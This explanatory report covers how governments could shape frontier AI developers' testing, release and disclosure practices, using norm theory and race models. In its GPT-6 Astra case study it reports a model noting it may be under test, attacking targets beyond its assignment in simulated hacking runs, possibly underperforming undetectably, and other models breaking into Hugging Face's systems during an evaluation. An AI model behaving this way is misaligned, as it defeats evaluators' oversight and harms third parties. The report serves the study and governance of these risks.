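# How governments can change the way AI developers test, release and share information about their models

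## What AI developers do before and at release

A few companies train the most capable AI models. Before each release, they decide which tests to run, who may use the model first, and what to tell the public, governments and one another. In the United States, no authority has to approve a new model, and much of what companies do before a release follows practices they have developed since about 2023. Governments can change those practices with measures ranging from public appeals to bans.

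*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can be used in many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. The report's examples from March 2025 came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near this level of capability. Several laws define frontier developers by the amount of computation used in training and the company's revenue.

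### Testing, release and information sharing

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Capability tests measure, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a well-defended computer system or speed up AI research. Behaviour tests check whether the model misreports its work or oversteps the limits of a task. Testers usually check safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get round the model's refusals with prompts called jailbreaks.

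Developers do much of this testing themselves. Specialist firms, non-profit groups and government institutes also test models, often in a hurry. Some of these outside testers get no access before release, some get less than a week, and some get more than twenty working days.

How a developer responds to a bad test result depends on its safety framework, the published rules on which results call for which safeguards. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also graded only documents, so a developer may do more or less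 than its framework promises. A more stubborn problem is that most of the frameworks attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to the largest decisions, such as a pause in development, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word.

Developers can release a model to a few users or to many. The narrowest release is internal deployment, in which a developer uses the model inside the company, before public release or without one. A slightly wider release gives access to a few vetted customers. General release usually runs through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can then watch how customers use the model, and can switch it off. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days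 of unveiling them, to comply with a directive from President Trump against their use by foreign nationals, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Developers cannot switch off a model with open weights, because they have published the weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download the model, run it and alter it.

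In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a few users first, then to more. This has quickly become common for models with strong hacking ability. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to approved security partners and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek released open-weight models that month. DeepSeek's came to cost about $0.44 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, against $5.00 for OpenAI's then flagship, so the companies restricting access also faced cheap competitors that did not restrict it.

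Developers share very different amounts of information with different audiences. The public gets the safety framework and, with each major model, a system card, the developer's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Governments can get the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, as The Decoder reported in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Trump's June 2026 executive order invites developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days with their strongest models before other partners see them. It rules out compulsory licensing and uses a classified benchmark to determine which models it covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government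 access to frontier models*. The White House settled the details in August but had not released them by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Information sharing between rival developers is the hardest part of this process to observe from outside. Developers have reason to keep their training methods from competitors, but they also benefit from sharing what they know about attacks, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's.

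### One release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

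On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, began automatically monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), and promised tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations. It separately halted certain training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

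The evidence on Astra's hacking ability was strong but not uniform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts had the model attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after 12 more hours it had one against the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, had Astra attempt 226 tasks on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI went by the more alarming result and, in *Path to Astra* (2026), designated the model Critical on 1 September, the first to reach that level.

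Outside testers had little time to study Astra's behaviour. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days. In 41.1% of samples at one setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it recorded were not substantial evidence in either direction. The UK AI Security Institute also had limited time and could not finish part of its programme. It did find that, in simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly.

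OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model will also do more for some users than for others. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real) under standard access, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a tier for verified defenders.

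OpenAI published a one-page *Safety overview* (2026) and a very long system card for Astra on the same day, and revised the card on three later dates that month. Both documents contain unfavourable findings. Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, and OpenAI admits in the card that it probably could not reliably detect the model deliberately underperforming in a test. The section on safeguards summarises an internal report that OpenAI says it has withheld because some details would help attackers.

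How much of this did a law require? American law, for the most part, reached these steps only through OpenAI's own promises.

| Step | Standing under American law |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | A duty in California for large frontier developers |
| Stronger safeguards for a Critical model, including inside the company | OpenAI's own rule, with possible fines in California for breaking it |
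| Public warning on 7 August | OpenAI's choice |
| Tests by outside groups and governments | Voluntary |
| Small first group of users | OpenAI's choice |
| System card | Partly a duty, since California also requires a report at release; much of the detail was OpenAI's choice |

California's SB 53 makes developers' promises legally enforceable. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Developers that sign the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

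Some release restrictions also fall between legal duty and free choice. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. It did so at the administration's request, Gorge News Center reported, and OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were picking customers company by company with no law authorizing them to do so. Such a request is not legally binding, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

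### Why these practices are norms

A norm is a practice that most members of a group follow, partly because they expect the others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. A company policy doesn't depend on such expectations, since a firm could test its models thoroughly whatever its rivals did. But frontier developers do take their rivals into account. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve safety frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. If a rival has already released a model with similar dangers and weaker safeguards, a developer can argue that its own release adds little risk and lower its safeguards too, which gives the next developer a lower standard to compare itself with.

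The spread of particular practices is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The number of companies whose models CAISI tests before release rose from two to five, and two developers restricted their best hacking models within the same month. The companies may have acted alike without copying each other, because they were building similar tools at the same time, faced similar dangers and were under pressure from the same officials.

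The norms are also uneven. Leading developers now commonly publish some kind of framework, but Bommasani and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that the industry had not yet settled on norms of transparency. They listed training data, safety practices and pre-release testing among the subjects on which outsiders knew too little. Developers could improve considerably by copying each other. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% on Stelling and colleagues' scale, three times the median.

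Because AI developers watch one another, a government rule that changes what a few of them do may lead the rest to follow, but exempting a few may give all of them a reason to do less.

### The instruments, and two questions to ask of each

The mildest tool is persuasion, in which officials urge companies to act in a certain way and collect their pledges. Disclosure rules require developers to publish information such as their frameworks and test results. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections let others check what developers disclose. Taxes, subsidies and liability for harm leave the decision with the company but change how much a careless release would cost it. Time and place restrictions allow a model but limit when, where, how or for whom a developer may release it. The strictest tools are licences, which require official permission to train, use or release a model, and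 bans, which prohibit the activity.

The first question about any government measure is whether it reduces or increases competitive pressure, meaning the gain a developer expects from testing less or releasing earlier than its rivals. Requiring every developer to wait a month before release leaves their order largely unchanged, but requiring only one to wait gives the others a month to catch up.

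It is just as important to ask whether the instrument exposes practices or moves them to where the public, rivals or the regulator can no longer observe them. Much depends on the trigger, the condition that makes a rule apply. OpenAI was using Astra internally before the first outside customer had access, and it designed some of the public version's safeguards from that experience. A rule triggered by public release would not have covered that period.

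## How a law can change a shared practice

Governments usually change behaviour by making it cheaper, more expensive or illegal. In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996) argued that they can also do it by changing norms, and that this may be the cheapest and most effective way. He wrote about smokers, litterers and hockey players rather than companies, but his account matters for AI because it explains how a practice that most members of a group dislike can last for years and then quickly disappear.

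### Norms as taxes and subsidies

When people choose between two actions, they consider how each will affect their reputation and their opinion of themselves, as well as what it is worth in itself. Norms therefore discourage conduct that others disapprove of and encourage conduct that others admire. Sunstein illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars. On the way to their cars, some drivers saw a stranger working for Cialdini pick up a fast-food bag from the street and put it in a bin. Almost none of these drivers who noticed the flyer threw it on the ground, compared with more than a third of drivers in the control group.

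No single person or company can change how others see a practice. A smoker can't decide whether other people find smoking daring or pathetic. Likewise, a developer that delays a model for more tests can't decide whether investors will see the delay as care or as a sign of trouble. People who would all prefer a different norm may therefore keep the old one, because each has reason to let someone else risk going first.

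People also follow norms they privately reject, so a norm can look much stronger than it is. Sunstein's examples are apartheid in South Africa and communist rule in Eastern Europe. Opposition to both was widespread but mostly invisible, and both collapsed faster than anyone expected. He calls a rapid shift to a new norm a "norm cascade". Each person who adopts the new norm makes it easier for the next person to do so. "Norm entrepreneurs" try to start cascades by announcing their own commitment, building coalitions and making it easier for others to break the old norm.

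A shared practice is fragile in this way only when developers privately disagree with it. If they test little because they sincerely think more tests would be useless, they have no hidden wish to test more, and a government would have to convince or compel them.

### Five tools, from mild to intrusive

Sunstein lists five tools with which a government can change norms. The counterparts for AI are illustrations.

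| Tool | Sunstein's examples | Possible counterpart for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Education, meaning plain statements of fact | Information on the risks of smoking | A government institute publishes what it found when it tested models |
| Persuasion, including rhetoric and vivid images | The "Just Say No" campaign against drugs | Ministers urge developers to sign a pledge on testing |
| Economic instruments | Taxes on alcohol and tobacco, public support for education | A tax credit for tests by outside groups |
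| Time, place and manner restrictions | No smoking in public places, violent television only at certain hours | Vetted defenders get a strong hacking model before the public does |
| Coercion | Compulsory seat belts and recycling, bans on certain drugs | A ban on the release of untested models |

The tools are ordered by how much choice each leaves, which is a poor guide to how well it works. Sunstein thinks it almost certain that government information about health risks helped to change norms on smoking. He is much less impressed by "Just Say No", because teenagers who distrust the speaker may decide to say yes. Smoking among black American teenagers fell to about a quarter of its earlier level within a decade, while the rate among white teenagers barely changed. Officials could not explain the difference. Sunstein suspects that changing norms played a large part, possibly helped by a private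 poster campaign in Harlem, and he notes that the same posters would have had a different meaning if they had come from the government.

Disclosure duties and audits do not fit neatly into any one category on this list because they coerce the developer, which must publish its results or let an inspector in, while also educating everyone else.

### Payoffs, beliefs and meanings

A law can change conduct by changing its payoffs, people's beliefs about others, or what the conduct means. A single law can do all three at once.

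The most familiar way for a law to change a practice is through fines, subsidies and liability, which change what a company gains from an action. These can influence even a company that doesn't care what others think of it. Posner and Rasmusen, in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (1999), give this as a reason to back norms with law, since some people have no reputation to lose but can still lose money or liberty. But penalties depend on detection. Nadler, in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* (2017), cites research in which the expected likelihood and severity of punishment explained only 5% of the variation in illegal drug use. A penalty for careless testing could be similarly weak if nobody outside the company can see the tests.

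The legal scholar Richard McAdams, as summarised by Nadler, argues that a law can change behaviour by changing what people believe. A "No Smoking" sign makes it easy for non-smokers to join in confronting anyone who lights up. Smokers expect this and put their cigarettes away without police involvement. A new seat-belt law gives people evidence of what legislators know about the danger and what other citizens think about belts. People who already favoured belts also learn that others agree with them. A testing law could inform AI developers in the same ways, which would matter most if each had wrongly assumed that the others thought testing was a waste of time.

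Changing what people expect others to do works best when everyone wants to do what the others do. Drivers at a stop sign, for example, mainly want to avoid a crash. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, everyone had to change overnight, which the government could arrange but individual drivers could not. Developers might follow a law just as readily if it only set a common format for test results. Requiring a delay before release is harder, because a company may want its rivals to wait while it releases its own model without delay.

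A law can also change what people take an action to mean. A law's expressive effect is the effect it has by stating what is acceptable, apart from its penalties. Legal scholars often use the term for changes in belief as well. Sunstein gives the example of laws on litter and on cleaning up after dogs, which the authorities hardly ever prosecute people for breaking. People obey these laws partly because they help to define what people should be ashamed of.

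His hockey helmet example shows why a group may want a law that overrides its members' own choices. Players may go bareheaded because wearing a helmet looks cowardly, even though they would like the protection. Telling them about head injuries won't help if they already know the danger. They want a rule that makes everyone wear a helmet, because then wearing one would no longer look cowardly. A compulsory test before release could likewise let an AI developer test its model without the fear of looking slow or timid.

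Sunstein admits that such rules have losers. Some players hate helmets however many others wear them, and a rule that nearly everyone wants is easier to defend than one with a bare majority behind it. A developer whose main advantage is speed would likewise lose from a testing rule. But unlike a helmet, which protects its wearer, much AI testing protects people outside the company, so a government can justify a testing rule even if most developers oppose it. Those developers would comply less readily than if they had wanted the rule.

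A law's effect on a shared practice also depends on the penalty. Lessig (1996), in *Social Meaning and Social Norms*, compares two measures against duelling. A ban added the risk of jail, but a gentleman who refused a challenge still looked like a coward. Disqualifying duellists from public office gave him an honourable reason to refuse, because a gentleman also had a duty to serve his community. Others could no longer be sure that he refused out of fear. Lessig calls this ambiguation. A government might try something similar by buying AI services only from developers that complete certain tests. A company that postponed a release to run those tests could then say it was qualifying for government contracts.

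Sometimes a government needs to remove an ambiguity instead. People can read a fine as condemnation or simply as the price of doing something, and the second reading may weaken the norm the fine was meant to support. Lessig takes a remedy called "tying" from the legal scholar Dan Kahan. The court adds a penalty that clearly condemns the act, such as a short prison term or a public shaming.

Lessig also uses social meaning to explain why norms break down abruptly. Paying taxes is merely normal when almost everyone does it, but once most people cheat, an honest taxpayer looks like a "chump", which gives people another reason not to pay.

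### A cascade among five developers

A made-up example shows how such jumps can happen. Suppose that each of five developers, A to E, has a threshold, which is the number of other developers that must adopt a testing practice before it will do the same. A developer with a threshold of 0 tests whatever the others do, and one with a threshold of 4 waits for all the others.

| Case | A | B | C | D | E | Developers that end up testing |
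|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B is more hesitant | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B is more hesitant, but a law makes it test | 0 | Must test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With evenly spaced thresholds, A starts testing and B follows. C joins after seeing two others test, D after seeing three, and E after seeing four. If B's threshold rises from 1 to 2, A still starts, but B and C each need to see two developers testing, and D and E need to see even more, so only A tests. The average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2. An observer who saw that four of the five companies weren't testing might conclude that the industry opposes the practice, although each of the four would adopt it if enough others did.

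A law that requires B to test gives C the second adopter it was waiting for, and D and E then follow, so binding one company changes the conduct of four. Binding C, D or E instead would work just as well, because any second adopter is enough to restart the cascade. If the thresholds stayed the same, the government could later repeal the law and B would still test, because four others would be testing and B needs only two.

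The result is sensitive to the companies' exact thresholds, which a government can't observe. If B and C both had thresholds of 3, a law that bound B alone would produce only two adopters, and the government would have to bind a second company. Cascades can also run backwards. If A drops the practice after all five companies in the evenly spaced case have adopted it, E sees only three others testing and stops. D then sees only two and stops, and C and B follow. Exempting A from a rule that the others follow voluntarily would therefore be a serious mistake if A tested less as a result.

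The example also assumes that each developer becomes more willing to test when others test. A company in a race may instead see a rival's testing delay as a chance to get ahead. Economists study this temptation using a game between two developers.

### From people to companies

Companies feel neither guilt nor shame, although the people who run them may. Of the six penalties for breaking a norm that Posner and Rasmusen describe, guilt and shame need a person to feel them. The other four could reach a company:

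- Automatic penalties follow without anyone's intervention, as when a driver on the wrong side of the road crashes. A developer that skips a test may damage its own systems with the model.
- Informational penalties arise because the breach reveals something. A customer that hears about a skipped test may suspect the developer of cutting other corners.
- One other party may punish the offender at some cost to itself. A senior researcher resigns, or a business partner ends a contract.
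- Many people may each do a little, as when a man finds after his divorce that nobody invites him to dinner. Job applicants, customers and investors could all begin to avoid the company.

Informational penalties look the most dependable, because whoever imposes one also benefits from it. An insurer that charges a careless developer more protects itself against a bad risk. By contrast, an employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary, and may hope that a colleague will resign instead. This suggests that a government should pay particular attention to what insurers and business customers can learn about developers, though their pressure may not outweigh the profit from an early release.

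Businesses do follow norms without a court forcing them to. Posner and Rasmusen note that commercial norms arose before courts enforced them, and the diamond trade is a well-known modern case. But according to *Reconceiving the Internal and Social Enforcement Effects of Expressive Regulation* (2016), nearly all legal scholars think that enforcement without courts works only in small, close-knit groups. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that norms for managing shared resources arise more readily in small groups whose members have similar interests. Frontier developers are few, but their interests differ, since some sell access to models while others give the weights away, and they answer to rival governments. The 2016 article suggests that regulators can get around the problem of size by publishing information on a large scale, which smaller groups whose members know one another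 can then use to judge their own members. For AI, those might be groups of engineers or corporate buyers.

All of these outside penalties depend on someone discovering the violation. Posner and Rasmusen observe that privacy weakens norms because it deprives neighbours and gossips of the information they need. They add that a person who fears only exposure does best to break the norm and not get caught. A company with no commitment of its own to the norm is in much the same position. Stronger outside pressure could therefore lead a developer to test more, or to move its careless work to models it uses only internally.

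### Unpredictable effects and informal coercion

Posner and Rasmusen accept that governments can support norms, but they think the effects are so hard to predict that governments should often not intervene. Their main example is an imaginary labour market in which nine workers in ten are steady and the tenth is wild and less productive. Employers can't tell them apart directly, but they can see who is married. Steady workers like marriage, while wild workers dislike it so much that they stay single even though employers pay married people more. Marriage has no effect on anyone's work, but employers can use it to identify the steady workers. If the government subsidises marriage generously enough, wild workers marry too, and employers can no longer tell who is steady.

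Voluntary testing may similarly help customers identify careful developers, if only those developers currently invite outsiders to test their models. A law that made every developer pass an easy test would make careful developers harder to identify while adding little safety. A demanding test would avoid much of this problem, because customers would know that every developer on the market had met a high standard.

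A second risk is that a penalty can strengthen the practice it punishes. Once duelling is illegal, a man who fights a duel shows even more clearly that he puts honour above his own safety. Posner and Rasmusen also worry about timing. Customs of private vengeance declined slowly, while police and courts improved. If the customs had collapsed suddenly, nothing would have been ready to replace them. AI developers could leave a similar gap if they abandoned their own testing when a licensing law passed, before the new agency had hired its experts.

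There are good answers to much of this objection. Posner and Rasmusen concede that a government that supplements the penalties behind a norm, rather than replacing them, is likely to intrude less than many other forms of regulation. They also agree with Lessig that disqualification from office was the right penalty for duelling, so governments can sometimes foresee how people will interpret a penalty. Sunstein adds that governments affect norms whatever they do, so staying out is not neutral. The objection remains strong against a law whose whole benefit depends on a cascade, but it is much weaker against a testing rule that would be worth having even if it changed only the companies it binds.

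Muldoon (2018) warns in *Understanding Norms and Changing Them* that when a state coerces people less and relies more on norms, it can create informal coercion that is harmful and hard to remove. He draws on John Stuart Mill, who feared the pressure of public opinion as well as the law, and held that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Muldoon argues that governments will sometimes have to redesign norms to free people from this pressure, but because that is difficult, he suggests that they change norms through public deliberation.

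A possible reply to Muldoon comes from Nadler's dispute with the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Schauer holds that a law which works through norms merely outsources its coercion to private people. Nadler answers that people form their beliefs and goals in groups from the start. If every social norm is coercive, then so is all of social life, and the word "coercive" no longer distinguishes anything. Her argument is convincing about norms in general, but it doesn't resolve Muldoon's concern about particular norms, which can still be oppressive.

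Norms on AI testing are easier to defend under Mill's harm principle than many other norms, since they are meant to prevent harm to people outside the company. Informal enforcement is more troubling, because courts have procedures to protect the innocent, while a developer could lose customers over a false rumour that it had skipped a test. Officials can also use informal pressure to avoid those procedures. Lori Trahan made a similar complaint about the restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol. A published rule with a right of appeal would put more formal pressure on a company but also give it a way to object.

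## Why competition discourages testing, and what a rule can do about it

A developer that tests less than its rivals can release sooner. The incentive to do so depends on how much an early release is worth, how much the tests cost and who pays for accidents. A hypothetical game with two developers lets us change these factors one at a time.

### Two developers and one market

Developers A and B are about to release similar models into a market worth 100. Each decides whether to test its model without knowing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, they release together and take 50 each. If only one skips testing, it releases first and takes 80, leaving 20 for the other. Testing costs 10, while accidents cost a developer that skips testing 20 on average.

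| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A earns 40, B earns 40 | A earns 10, B earns 60 |
| A skips | A earns 60, B earns 10 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

If developer B tests, developer A earns 60 by skipping tests and 40 by testing. If B skips, A earns 30 by skipping and 10 by testing. Skipping earns A 20 more either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and earn 30 each, although each would earn 40 if both tested. Neither has misjudged the danger, because the payoffs already include the cost of accidents. A pledge to test wouldn't help either, since a developer that fully believed its rival's pledge would still gain 20 by skipping.

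This problem is harder than the cascade among five developers, where each company became more willing to test as others tested. Here, a rival's decision to test does not reduce what a company gains by skipping its own tests.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the government fines a developer 25 for skipping tests. A developer that skips then earns 35 if its rival tests and 5 if its rival skips, while one that tests still earns 40 or 10. Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, as it would be with any fine above 20. If the fine works, nobody pays it and both developers earn 40 instead of 30, so both have reason to ask for the rule, much like Sunstein's hockey players. But if the government discovers only half of all skipped tests, a fine of 25 costs 12.5 on average and both developers go back to skipping. At that detection rate, the fine would have to exceed 40.

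In this version of the game, a developer that skips testing risks its reputation instead of a fine. Customers and staff think badly of it if its rival tests, which lowers its payoff by 25. If both skip, neither stands out, so neither loses anything. A developer now does better by testing if its rival tests (40 against 35), but still does better by skipping if its rival skips (30 against 10). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both testing and both skipping, where neither developer gains by changing its choice alone.

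Norms work in roughly this way. A good norm can be hard to start because a developer that is unsure about its rival should test only if it thinks the rival is more than 80% likely to test. (At exactly 80%, testing and not testing both earn 34 on average.) A law could move both developers to the good outcome by making each more confident that the other will test.

A common waiting period removes the head start that a developer could gain by skipping tests. If neither developer may release before a certain date, and that date leaves enough time for the tests, the two split the market evenly whether or not they test. A developer that tests earns 40 and one that skips earns 30. Each therefore does better by testing, even without a penalty, and the government has to check only the release date, which is public, and not the tests.

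That result assumes that the market is still worth 100 after the wait, and that a careless developer bears enough of the losses from its own accidents. If most of the harm fell on other people and the developer expected to lose only 5, it would earn 45 by skipping the tests, so it would let the waiting period pass without testing. The wait also has to be compulsory. The 30-day period in Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary, so a developer that declines keeps its head start.

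### A rival outside the rule

The result changes if there is a third firm, C, which the rule doesn't cover, perhaps because it is based abroad. While A and B wait, C takes 60 of the market. A and B share the remaining 40 and end up with 10 each after paying for their tests. If there were no rule and all three skipped testing, each would take a third of the market and lose 20 to accidents, leaving about 13. A and B therefore oppose the waiting period, although they gained from it when they were the only two firms.

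A and B would still obey the rule, because a covered firm would earn nothing if it skipped its tests and 10 if it ran them. But they now have a reason to lobby for its repeal. Whether they support it depends on how much C can take during the wait. If that is less than about 53, A and B still prefer the rule to a race in which everyone skips testing, so a shorter wait might keep their support. The government could also apply the rule to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer trained it, although this would do little about open-weight models.

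The rule could benefit everyone else even though the companies oppose it, because it raises the share of the market served by tested models from zero to 40%. But the public could lose if C's models were much more dangerous than the ones they displaced.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Developers in the game know what early release is worth but nothing about who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what happens when developers learn who is ahead. In its model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

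The smaller µ is, the less skill matters and the more easily a team can win by cutting corners on safety. The remaining variables are the number of teams and their enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors compare three states of knowledge. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety slightly is then a little more likely to win, but a win is also a little more likely to end in disaster. The two effects balance at

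safety = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. In the second state, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams gamble more than strong ones. In the third, everyone knows everything, and the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. It has to cut corners just enough that the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to gamble on overtaking. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%.

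Setting enmity at 1 and µ at 2 in the formulas gives these overall risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge never lowers the risk in this table, but the order of the last two rows can change under other assumptions. With two teams, and with enmity and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. AI research was in roughly that state in 2013, when, as Armstrong and colleagues note, nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Developers now publish test scores with every major model, so governments can't realistically restore that ignorance.

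The teams in this model learn about capability but never about safety work. A developer that knows a rival's capability can judge how much risk it would have to take to catch up. If it also learns that the rival is spending two months on tests, it knows that it has time to do the same. So the result is not an argument against publishing safety frameworks, lists of tests or how much time outside testers had.

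In practice, safety information and capability information come mixed together. When OpenAI published Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed a safety test and also showed competitors how far it had come. A government could partly separate the two by having developers publish which tests they ran and which safeguards they added, but send detailed capability scores only to a regulator.

Disclosing safety work can also backfire if it reveals carelessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps but came with a growing risk that a winner would lose everything. Each player could see what the other had done. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by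 the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

These results call for some caution. The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful, and found no difference between 60% and 90%. They looked at how players reacted to each other only afterwards. The players were also online volunteers rather than companies. Still, the pattern fits the reputation version of the two-developer game, where carelessness is the best reply to carelessness.

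### Races in which rivals can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about hidden capability. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, a permanent race is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival won't. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it first lets the rival catch up. The difference is small,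 but the leader still won't slow down unless the rival will too.

Secrecy matters because firms use the threat of a future race to keep each other in check. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, it can speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer the delay between development and deployment, the larger the lead. In the middle range, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators follow their internal work. A disclosure rule triggered by public release would not shorten the delay.

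Information about capability does harm in one model and good in the other because developers can use it differently. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect and punish a rival that breaks away. A government that makes developers reveal their progress would therefore do well to set a common pace or testing standard at the same time. Otherwise, the disclosure may only help the second-placed company learn how close it is to the leader.

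The same reasoning applies to the two-developer game if A and B expect to compete again. Suppose each tests as long as the other does, and both stop testing forever once either has skipped. A developer that cheats earns 60 once and 30 from then on, instead of 40 every time. Cheating brings no gain if the chance of another similar release is always at least two-thirds. If the other developer discovers a skipped test only after two releases, the chance has to be at least about 82%. And if developers think the next release might decide the race permanently, future punishment will hardly deter anyone.

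### When a rule helps and when it only slows development

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows that whether firms benefit from a rule that makes them all test depends on how dangerous careless work is. In the paper's model, developers compete over many rounds for a large final prize. Careless developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more. Some use a conditional strategy, working safely at first and then doing whatever their rival did in the previous round.

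In one example, a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but has a 60% chance of a setback. Earnings are counted per round, so finishing sooner raises them. If the prize is worth 1 per round at the careful speed, two careful developers get 0.5 each. A careless developer facing a careful one gets 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the careful one gets almost nothing. Two careless developers get 0.3 each. These payoffs have the same structure as those in the earlier two-developer game, with slightly different numbers.

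Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/speed, which is 33% here. But carefulness spreads by imitation only if the chance is above 1 − 1/(3 × speed), or 78%, because a careful developer also has to make up for the races it loses to careless ones.

| Chance of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What they end up doing | Effect of enforcing safe work |
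|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | Little, since they already comply |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Careless work | Raises their average earnings |
| Below 33% | Careless work | Careless work | Slows development and lowers earnings |

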